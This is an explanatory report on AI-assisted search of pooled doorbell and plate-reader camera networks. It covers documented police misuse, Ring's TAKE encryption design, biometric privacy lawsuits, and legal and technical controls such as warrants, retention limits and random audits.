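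The case closest to AI search of a pooled private camera network comes from New Orleans. A Washington Post investigation published in May 2025 found that Project NOLA had sent live face recognition alerts to city police for about two years. Its software compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent alerts about matches to officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use face recognition only to search for specific suspects in violent crimes, and only through examiners at a state-run centre. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts in April 2025 and ordered a review of whether they complied with the ordinance.

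These were live alerts, not searches of recorded video, but they show how a private operator can give police a capability that local rules restrict. Reporters exposed the practice. There was no public log of Project NOLA's searches where a resident could have found it.

### Is misuse of doorbell video rare, or hard to see?

No documented case appears to involve an officer using AI search of pooled doorbell video to follow someone for personal reasons. This may be because such abuse is rare. Police cannot search Ring's archive themselves, so an officer who wants footage has to involve an owner or a judge. An officer who wanted to follow an ex-girlfriend would find a plate reader far easier to use. Steffman demanded access to Bakely's own Ring doorbell while they were together, but used Flock to follow her around town.

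The other explanation is that misuse happens and nobody finds out. Reporters and victims exposed many plate-reader cases because police hold the logs, which public records laws often cover, and anyone can look up their own plate on a website. Ring and Project NOLA are private, so outsiders usually can't request their internal records, and a pedestrian has no plate number to look up. The Institute for Justice's list would not include such a case anyway, because it covers only fixed plate readers.

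Repeated searches for one person would also be harder to detect with auditing software if they used descriptions instead of plate numbers. A supervisor can easily spot 600 searches for one plate. But an officer looking for a woman by her clothes might type "red coat and pushchair" on Monday and "grey jacket" on Tuesday, and nothing in the log would link the two entries to the same woman.

However, AI searches can leave a visible record. Flock's log of an agency's own searches has a field for the text an officer types, according to Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*. Such a log could show officers searching for people by description. Whether these searches are visible depends mostly on who keeps the log and who may read it.

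Even plate-reader searches have recently become harder to see. "Network audit logs" record outside agencies' searches of a department's cameras, and EFF credits them with exposing surveillance of protesters, immigrants and people seeking abortions. In the summer of 2026 Flock removed the searching officer's name, the plate and the typed reason from these logs. It said that activists had used them to identify undercover officers and that nearly 200 police leaders had complained. The searching agency still has the full record, but it has the most reason not to release it. Have I Been Flocked gets most of its data from network logs, so a future victim in Bakely's position may find nothing there.

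Both explanations predict few known abuses, so waiting for more scandals will not show which is right. An independent auditor could draw a random sample of searches from a system that includes private cameras and try to trace each one to a case file. If all of 3,000 sampled searches proved legitimate, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the system's searches were improper (3 ÷ 3,000). If dozens could not be traced to a case, the lack of known scandals would reflect poor detection.

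An auditor could also compare two separate ways of finding misuse. Suppose that reporters studying the logs identify 30 officers, an internal audit identifies 40, and 12 officers are on both lists. The internal audit has then caught 12 of the reporters' 30, or 40 percent. If it caught the same share of all offenders, the total would be:

40 ÷ 0.4 = 100

The two lists together name 58 officers (30 + 40 − 12), so 42 would remain undetected. The estimate is valid only if appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other. Departments often start an audit because a reporter has asked about a particular officer, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

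### How far does the plate-reader record carry over?

The documented abuse is good evidence of how officers behave. Officers who can search plate readers often work in departments that can also open private cameras through a hub, and they have the same supervisors and personal motives whichever system they use. Some officers misused a database even though it logged every search under their names, so there is little reason to expect all of them to behave better with video.

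The number of plate-reader cases tells us much less about how often officers would abuse video search. Many of those cases depended on an officer being able to search without asking anyone, and on a plate number staying the same. Officers can also search a hub such as Fusus without asking anyone, where owners have connected their cameras. An officer could use it to watch a former partner's house through a camera across the street, without AI. Following her across the city by her clothes would be slower and less reliable than following her plate, at least with current software. Face recognition would make the system more like a plate reader, because a face also stays the same from day to day, but most home cameras recognize faces only at short range.

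Police cannot search Ring's archive, so the record of plate-reader abuse is a weak guide to what officers do with Ring. The 2017 case is a better guide to the risk from Ring's employees, although Ring has since restricted their access. If Ring or another company let police search across households, the comparison with plate readers would be much closer.

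## Which controls would limit the harm?

Laws, company rules and product design can limit misuse at five points: when a camera records, when someone stores the video, when owners pool it, when someone searches it, and when someone acts on the result. Early controls protect people even from searches nobody has thought of yet. Later controls leave the archive intact for real investigations, but they work only if someone enforces them.

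### Keeping passers-by out of the picture

The most direct control is to film less. Owners can point a doorbell camera at their own step, or use a setting such as Ring's privacy zones to black out part of the picture. No officer, employee or future software can search pavement the camera never recorded. However, the owner can no longer show police a parcel thief's getaway car.

US law mostly leaves this choice to the owner. European law gives the owner less freedom. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that filming a public space, even partly, is not a "purely personal or household activity", so data protection law applies to the owner. František Ryneš, whose family had suffered several attacks, had fixed a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic. It filmed his entrance, the public path and the entrance to the house opposite. After someone broke a window in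 October 2007, Ryneš gave the police a recording that helped them identify two suspects, one of whom objected that the recording was unlawful.

The court didn't ban such cameras and accepted that protecting a home and family can justify them. But owners who film the street need such a justification and may keep recordings only as long as they need them. They also have duties towards the people they film, who can ask for a copy of the footage or for its deletion. Passers-by in most of the United States have no such rights. Even in Europe, passers-by still have to work out which houses filmed them, and regulators probably look at few doorbell cameras unless someone complains.

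### Deleting recordings sooner

New Hampshire has one of the strictest limits on storage. Its police must delete plate readings within three minutes unless a reading matches a wanted vehicle or leads to an arrest or citation. Officers can still receive an alert about a stolen car, but they can't look up where somebody drove last week. Virginia set a limit of 21 days in 2025, and Flock now recommends seven.

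In the Oklahoma drug case, *Kyle*, the deputy found more than 50 sightings of one car over a month. At the same rate, Virginia's limit would have left about 35 and Flock's new default about 12. Twelve sightings can still be enough to single out one car, as the Guangzhou data showed, but they reveal less about habits that take weeks to appear. A short limit offers even less protection against an officer who searches every day. Michael Steffman, the Georgia police chief who tracked his former girlfriend, sometimes texted her within minutes of a trip.

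If Flock is right that 90 percent of searches fall within a week of collection, a seven-day limit would delete the records needed for about one search in ten. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 60-day limit for California in 2025, partly because police may not know until later that they need a reading, as in a cold case. Police can avoid much of this loss by saving the records from around a known crime and letting the rest expire, but if a victim reports a crime months later, those records will already be gone. Defence lawyers would also need a quick way to save a recording before the system deletes it.

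### How TAKE encryption works

A company can also keep video but give up its ability to open it. Ring's earlier default encryption protected stored recordings from outsiders, but Ring's own cloud services could open them at any time. In August 2026 Ring announced a replacement, Throw Away the Key Encryption, or TAKE. Amazon says that the rollout began in September and that TAKE will become the default for all Ring customers worldwide once it is complete. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), a white paper on the design, describes these steps:

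1. The camera encrypts its video with a key that changes every five minutes, so it uses 288 keys a day. Older cameras can't do this, so Ring encrypts their video when it reaches the company's servers.
2. The owner's phones, tablets and web browsers keep the keys. Ring holds a copy in an isolated part of its cloud that its staff can't log in to.
3. For 24 hours, Ring's services can use the keys to run features that are active on the owner's account, such as Video Search.
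4. As each key passes 24 hours, Ring destroys its copy, of which it has no backup. The encrypted video stays on its servers.
5. If the owner later plays an old clip, or turns on a feature that needs old video, the app sends Ring the right key. Ring discards the key when it has finished processing.

Ring destroys old keys by overwriting the secret number from which it computes them. It replaces the secret, s, with f(s), where f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Ring can derive later keys from f(s), but it can't recover s or the keys derived from it. Ring's cloud also can't request a key from the app, which sends one only after the owner does something that requires it.

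This design would have largely prevented the Ring employee's spying on women in 2017. It would also have hindered the hackers who broke into customers' accounts, because a stolen password alone doesn't open encrypted video. A new device also needs a key from the owner's other devices or from a recovery method, such as a twelve-word passphrase.

Under Ring's new encryption system, police who serve the company with a valid legal order will get video files they can't open. Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* reports that a Ring spokesperson confirmed this and said the company would also provide non-video information. Police once used a warrant to Ring to obtain footage from more than 20 cameras owned by Michael Larkin. Under the new system, they would also have needed a key from Larkin.

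TAKE hinders investigators most when the owner can't help. If the owner has disappeared, as Nancy Guthrie did, police might have to unlock the owner's phone or find a relative with shared access. By default, Ring also stores a recovery key on newer cameras, which someone signed in to the owner's account can retrieve with a phone near the camera. If nobody can supply a key, video more than a day old is unreadable.

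### What TAKE leaves open

TAKE doesn't prevent a search of many households during the first 24 hours. Ring's guidelines for police list TAKE recordings among those the company can't access, yet its software opens them during that period to run customers' features. Ring's staff may well be unable to access the keys, but Ring writes the software that uses them, so the protection on the first day depends partly on what Ring decides to build. After that, the protection depends on the key having been destroyed.

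A version of Search Party that looked for people could therefore run under TAKE, checking each day's video while Ring still had the keys. In the earlier example of 2,000 cameras, searching one day's video instead of a month's would reduce the number of sightings from 18 million to 600,000, and the number of false matches from about 180 to about six. But repeating the search every day for a month would bring the total back to about 180 false matches. Police also often want video most in the hours after a crime, when Ring may still have the keys.

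Data that Ring computes from video, such as embeddings and face profiles, could also outlast the keys. Ring's white paper explains when the company deletes video keys but gives no schedule for deleting embeddings. If Ring keeps the embeddings as long as the clips, it could still rank a month of sightings by similarity without decrypting any video. That would produce a list of cameras and times where someone similar appeared, which is most of the information needed to build a mosaic.

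Owners can also approve searches of older video. The app sends whatever keys an action requires, so one tap could unlock a long stretch of recordings. If Ring asked owners to let its software check the past month of video for a missing child, many would probably agree, and the people recorded would have no say. TAKE also stops protecting a clip once an owner shares it.

Critics of Ring disagree about how much TAKE achieves. *Cold TAKE* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the digital rights group EFF, calls it at most a "speed bump". *Ring = ICE*, from the campaign group Fight for the Future, calls it "a big security improvement" over Ring's earlier practice. Both descriptions are reasonable, since TAKE does a lot to stop prying staff but much less to stop a search across households that Ring itself chooses to run. *Ring is throwing away its key to your videos* (Folgner, 2026) adds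 that the white paper includes no independent audit. An audit would be especially useful for checking the first 24 hours and the data that Ring derives from the video.

End-to-end encryption closes the 24-hour gap. Ring lets owners choose it for each camera, and EFF (2024) argued that it should be the default.

| | Earlier default | TAKE | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Ring's services open new video? | Yes | For 24 hours | No |
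| Can they open older video? | Yes | Only if the owner's app sends a key | No |
| Video Search and written descriptions | Available | Available | Unavailable |
| Sharing a camera with other users | Available | Available | Unavailable |
| Cameras that can't encrypt video themselves | Supported | Supported | Not supported |

Owners who choose end-to-end encryption can still watch live and recorded video, but they lose the search features that many of them pay for. Encryption protects only video recorded after they switch it on. It also prevents searching only while the analysis has to happen in the cloud. If a future camera computed embeddings itself and sent them to the company, software could search them without decrypting the video.

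### Asking before pooling

Ring includes eligible cameras in Search Party by default. If it asked owners to join instead, fewer cameras would take part, which would matter a great deal for tracking people. In the earlier example, a person who walked past ten cameras had a 97 percent chance of appearing in at least one usable record. If only one owner in ten joined, and owners decided independently, the chance would be:

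1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

Investigators would lose the same coverage when they looked for a robber, though they could still knock on the other nine doors. An opt-in rule also protects only the owner's choice. Owners have to turn on Familiar Faces themselves, but the visitors it scans never agreed to it.

Biometric consent laws let those visitors refuse a face scan. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people in writing and get their written permission before it scans their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. A doorbell can't practically get written permission from everyone who approaches it. Google therefore doesn't offer its familiar face detection on cameras in Illinois, according to the law firm Baird Holm's note *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026). The class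 action complaint in Hecht Partners' *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) states that Ring also withholds Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas, and Portland, Oregon.

The threat of lawsuits gives the Illinois law its force. According to the plaintiffs' account in Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), Google paid about $100 million to settle Illinois claims over face grouping in Google Photos, and $1.375 billion to Texas in a settlement that included face and voice data. In June 2026 a federal judge let iPhone users sue Apple as a group under the Illinois law over face recognition in the Photos app (Bloomberg Law, *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit*, 2026).

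Elsewhere, people have to rely on broader laws. Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in June 2026, alleging that Familiar Faces had collected Sigwalt's face data during visits to friends and relatives. The claims include intrusion upon seclusion (a traditional privacy claim) and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly from the data). Sigwalt also disputes Ring's stated deletion periods of 30 days for unrecognized faces and 180 days for recognized ones, alleging that Ring keeps saved profiles when a customer's subscription lapses and uses them again if the customer returns.

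Amazon and Ring asked the court in September to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that the software processed their faces, and that broad state laws can't create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorized, according to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026). The first argument shows a weakness in leaving enforcement to individuals, because visitors get no notice of a scan and the evidence of it is in the company's records. Courts could let plaintiffs see those records before deciding whether a scan occurred, but only if they don't dismiss the case first.

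Google faces similar claims. A July suit relies on California and Virginia privacy law, according to Daily Journal's *Class action claims Google Nest cameras collect facial data without consent* (2026). The court has since combined three suits into one, *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*, and given the plaintiffs until 19 October to file an amended complaint (Levine, *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, 2026).

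Even a strict biometric law leaves much of the mosaic problem unsolved. The Illinois law restricts companies but not police departments, and it covers face geometry but not clothing, so software could probably track someone through Chicago by their red jacket without breaking it. Such laws matter most for keeping face recognition out of home camera networks, because a face can link sightings years apart.

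### Requiring a warrant

Illinois also has a Protecting Household Privacy Act, in force since 2022, which bars police from obtaining data from a household electronic device without a warrant, the owner's consent or an emergency. This turns a company's policy of asking for a warrant into a legal duty that a new owner or chief executive can't drop. It adds little burden for investigators, since Ring already refuses to release video on a subpoena.

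The act gives passers-by less protection because the owner's consent is enough, and most footage requests depend on it. It covers devices intended mainly for household use, which probably excludes a shop's cameras or a plate reader at a homeowners association's gate. It also defines the protected data as information a person provides to the device, and a court might decide that someone who walks past has provided nothing.

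A law aimed at the mosaic problem would instead regulate searches that join recordings from many owners. It could let police accept a volunteered clip, or view an hour of one camera's footage from around the time of a reported crime, without a warrant. Police would need a warrant to follow a person across cameras or search for a description over a wide area. The law could also count all searches for the same person within 30 days as one search, so that officers couldn't avoid the warrant requirement by dividing a long search into short ones.

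Ring capped each police request at 12 hours and half a square mile, which showed that limits on time and area are workable. Such limits also make false matches less likely. A list of eligible offences could exclude minor cases, just as the federal wiretap law limits eavesdropping to specified crimes.

The main drawback of a warrant is delay, because an officer has to write down the evidence and wait for a judge. An exception for emergencies can cover a kidnapping in progress. Judges approve warrants readily, so the requirement would probably stop few well-documented requests. It would do more to stop officers with no case to present, such as Steffman, who would have had to invent a crime under oath to get permission for any of his searches.

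A warrant rule works only if the software enforces it. The system could block a wide search until the court enters an approval code, and then limit the officer to the cameras and hours in the warrant. Without such a check, an officer willing to type a false reason could also ignore the warrant rule.

### Checking who searched and why

Most systems rely on logs instead of approval in advance. A log helps only if someone compares its entries with real cases. Suppose an independent auditor checks a random share s of all searches. The chance of selecting at least one of an officer's n improper searches is:

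1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If an auditor checks one search in 100 at random, an officer who ran 600 improper searches has a 99.8 percent chance of having at least one of them checked. The chance is about 10 percent for an officer who ran ten and 1 percent for an officer who ran one. Random audits are therefore likely to catch someone who stalks a partner for months, but they would probably miss a single improper search, such as the Texas deputy's nationwide search for a woman who had allegedly had an abortion. To catch such searches, auditors could review every search that covers several states or mentions a protest, a clinic or immigration.

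Auditing a sample of searches is feasible. Norfolk's officers made 230,000 searches in the records that reporters examined, so a 1 percent sample would contain 2,300. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 383 hours. The auditor needs access to case files as well as the log, because "stolen" is a plausible reason for a search unless the auditor can check whether there was a theft.

State plate-reader laws add legal limits to these checks. Virginia's 2025 law restricts searches to listed purposes, such as criminal investigations and missing-person cases, and makes deliberate misuse a misdemeanour. Illinois has barred agencies since 2024 from sharing plate data to enforce immigration law or other states' abortion laws. The Illinois audit found that the ban alone hadn't kept federal border agents out of the state's data, but the ban gave officials grounds to cut off access.

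Some cities control purchases as well as searches. Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco require elected officials to approve surveillance technology publicly before police use it, which gives residents a chance to object. This process can tighten or loosen limits. In 2022 San Francisco used it to set rules for private cameras, which allowed police to watch them live for up to 24 hours in certain circumstances, with the owner's permission.

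New Orleans police received face recognition alerts from Project NOLA for about two years despite a city ordinance restricting the technology. A city can close that gap by applying its rules to any result its officers accept, whoever ran the software. It could also bar officers from asking a private operator for a search they are not allowed to run themselves.

### The European rule on identifying people in recordings

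The EU's AI Act regulates the search itself when police use software to identify people in recorded video by their faces or other biometric features. To look for a particular suspect, police need approval, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an authority whose decisions courts can review. If approval is refused, police must stop the search and delete the data. Each search must be necessary to investigate a specific offence, and untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person are illegal. Police must also record each use in the case file, and they may not make a decision against anyone based on the software's output alone.

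EU lawmakers have postponed this rule from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also has a wide exception, since police don't need approval to identify an unknown suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime. The face search that led police to Robert Dillon would probably have qualified, because they started with pictures of an unknown man at a restaurant. Searches by clothing may fall outside the rule, because a jacket isn't a biometric feature. In that case, European data protection law would still apply, but police wouldn't need this specific approval.

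### Controls on the use of results

Rules about arrests can prevent harm even after the software has made a mistake. Detroit police adopted one in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested after a false face match. Officers may not arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. The rule would have applied to Dillon, whom police arrested after only a match and a line-up. Detectives must find independent evidence, such as a phone record or a fingerprint. This takes time, but a sound case would usually need such evidence anyway.

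Disclosure helps a defendant find mistakes that the police missed. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the face recognition system that police had used, including its error rates. For a search of pooled cameras, the defence would also need the query, the score threshold and the other people the search returned. This information is already in the system, so handing it over takes little work. But disclosure comes after charges, and by then an innocent person may have spent weeks in jail.

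Excluding evidence gives police a reason to follow the rules in cases they hope to prosecute. The good-faith exception and the limits on who can challenge the evidence weaken that incentive, though a statute can extend the right to challenge it to anyone whose movements police searched. Exclusion does not deter an officer who is following an ex-girlfriend, because that officer never intends to use the evidence in court.

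Criminal penalties can apply to officers who misuse their access to a database, but the main federal computer crime law doesn't cover this misuse. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant who looked up a license plate for money had not broken that law, because officers with valid access to a database don't violate it by using the database for a bad reason. States therefore need their own offences. Georgia and Virginia have them, but Idaho's attorney general found none that covered a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car.

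Victims can also sue in some states. California lets people harmed by misuse of plate-reader data claim at least $2,500. But they first have to learn about the search, and Marci Bakely found out only because a website had published the logs. The federal wiretap law generally requires notice to the people named in an order within 90 days after the eavesdropping ends. A camera law could require similar notice to anyone police followed across a network, with a delay while the investigation continues.

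### Objections from police and vendors

Police leaders object that public logs could expose undercover officers and active investigations, and Flock has already cut details from its network logs in response. The danger is real, but an independent auditor can still see the full log, and the public can get a version months later without officers' names. A city could also let residents who prove they own a car find out whether anyone has searched for it, without publishing the plate.

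Vendors such as Flock also argue that their customers own the data and should decide how to use it. This has some merit because a town's elected council is more accountable than a company's product team. But a town can't check the searches of thousands of outside agencies, while the vendor can require a valid case number from all of them through the software that enables the sharing.

Another objection is that strict rules would stop willing owners from helping their neighbours. The search controls above apply when police search many owners' recordings together, and none of them would prevent a shopkeeper from giving police a clip of a robbery.

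With TAKE, the owner can still open the encrypted video, so police lose the company's help but can ask the owner for it or seek an order against the owner. They do lose some video when the owner is missing, dead or a suspect, so the common complaint that encryption hides evidence from investigators is partly right. That loss has to be weighed against the protection for millions of households whose recordings nobody has a reason to open.

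### Which control would stop which misuse?

The table rates each control by how much it would reduce five kinds of harm. The ratings are judgements based on how the controls work and on the cases above, because nobody has measured most of these effects. They assume that the control applies to the system being used, since a rule for Ring, for example, would not apply to a plate reader.

| Control | Staff watching private video | Officer stalking someone | Search that breaks local policy | Arrest after a false match | Month-long tracking |
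|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filming less of the street | Little | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly |
| Seven-day retention | Partly | Little | Little | Little | Mostly |
| TAKE encryption | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly |
| End-to-end encryption | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Little | Mostly |
| Opt-in pooling | No | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly |
| Biometric consent law for companies | No | Little | Little | Little | Partly |
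| Warrant that the software enforces | No | Mostly | Mostly | Little | Partly |
| Independent random audits | Partly | Mostly, if repeated | Partly | No | Partly |
| Independent evidence before arrest | No | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Disclosure to defendants | No | No | Little | Partly, after arrest | No |
| Penalties and private lawsuits | Partly | Partly | Partly | Little | Little |
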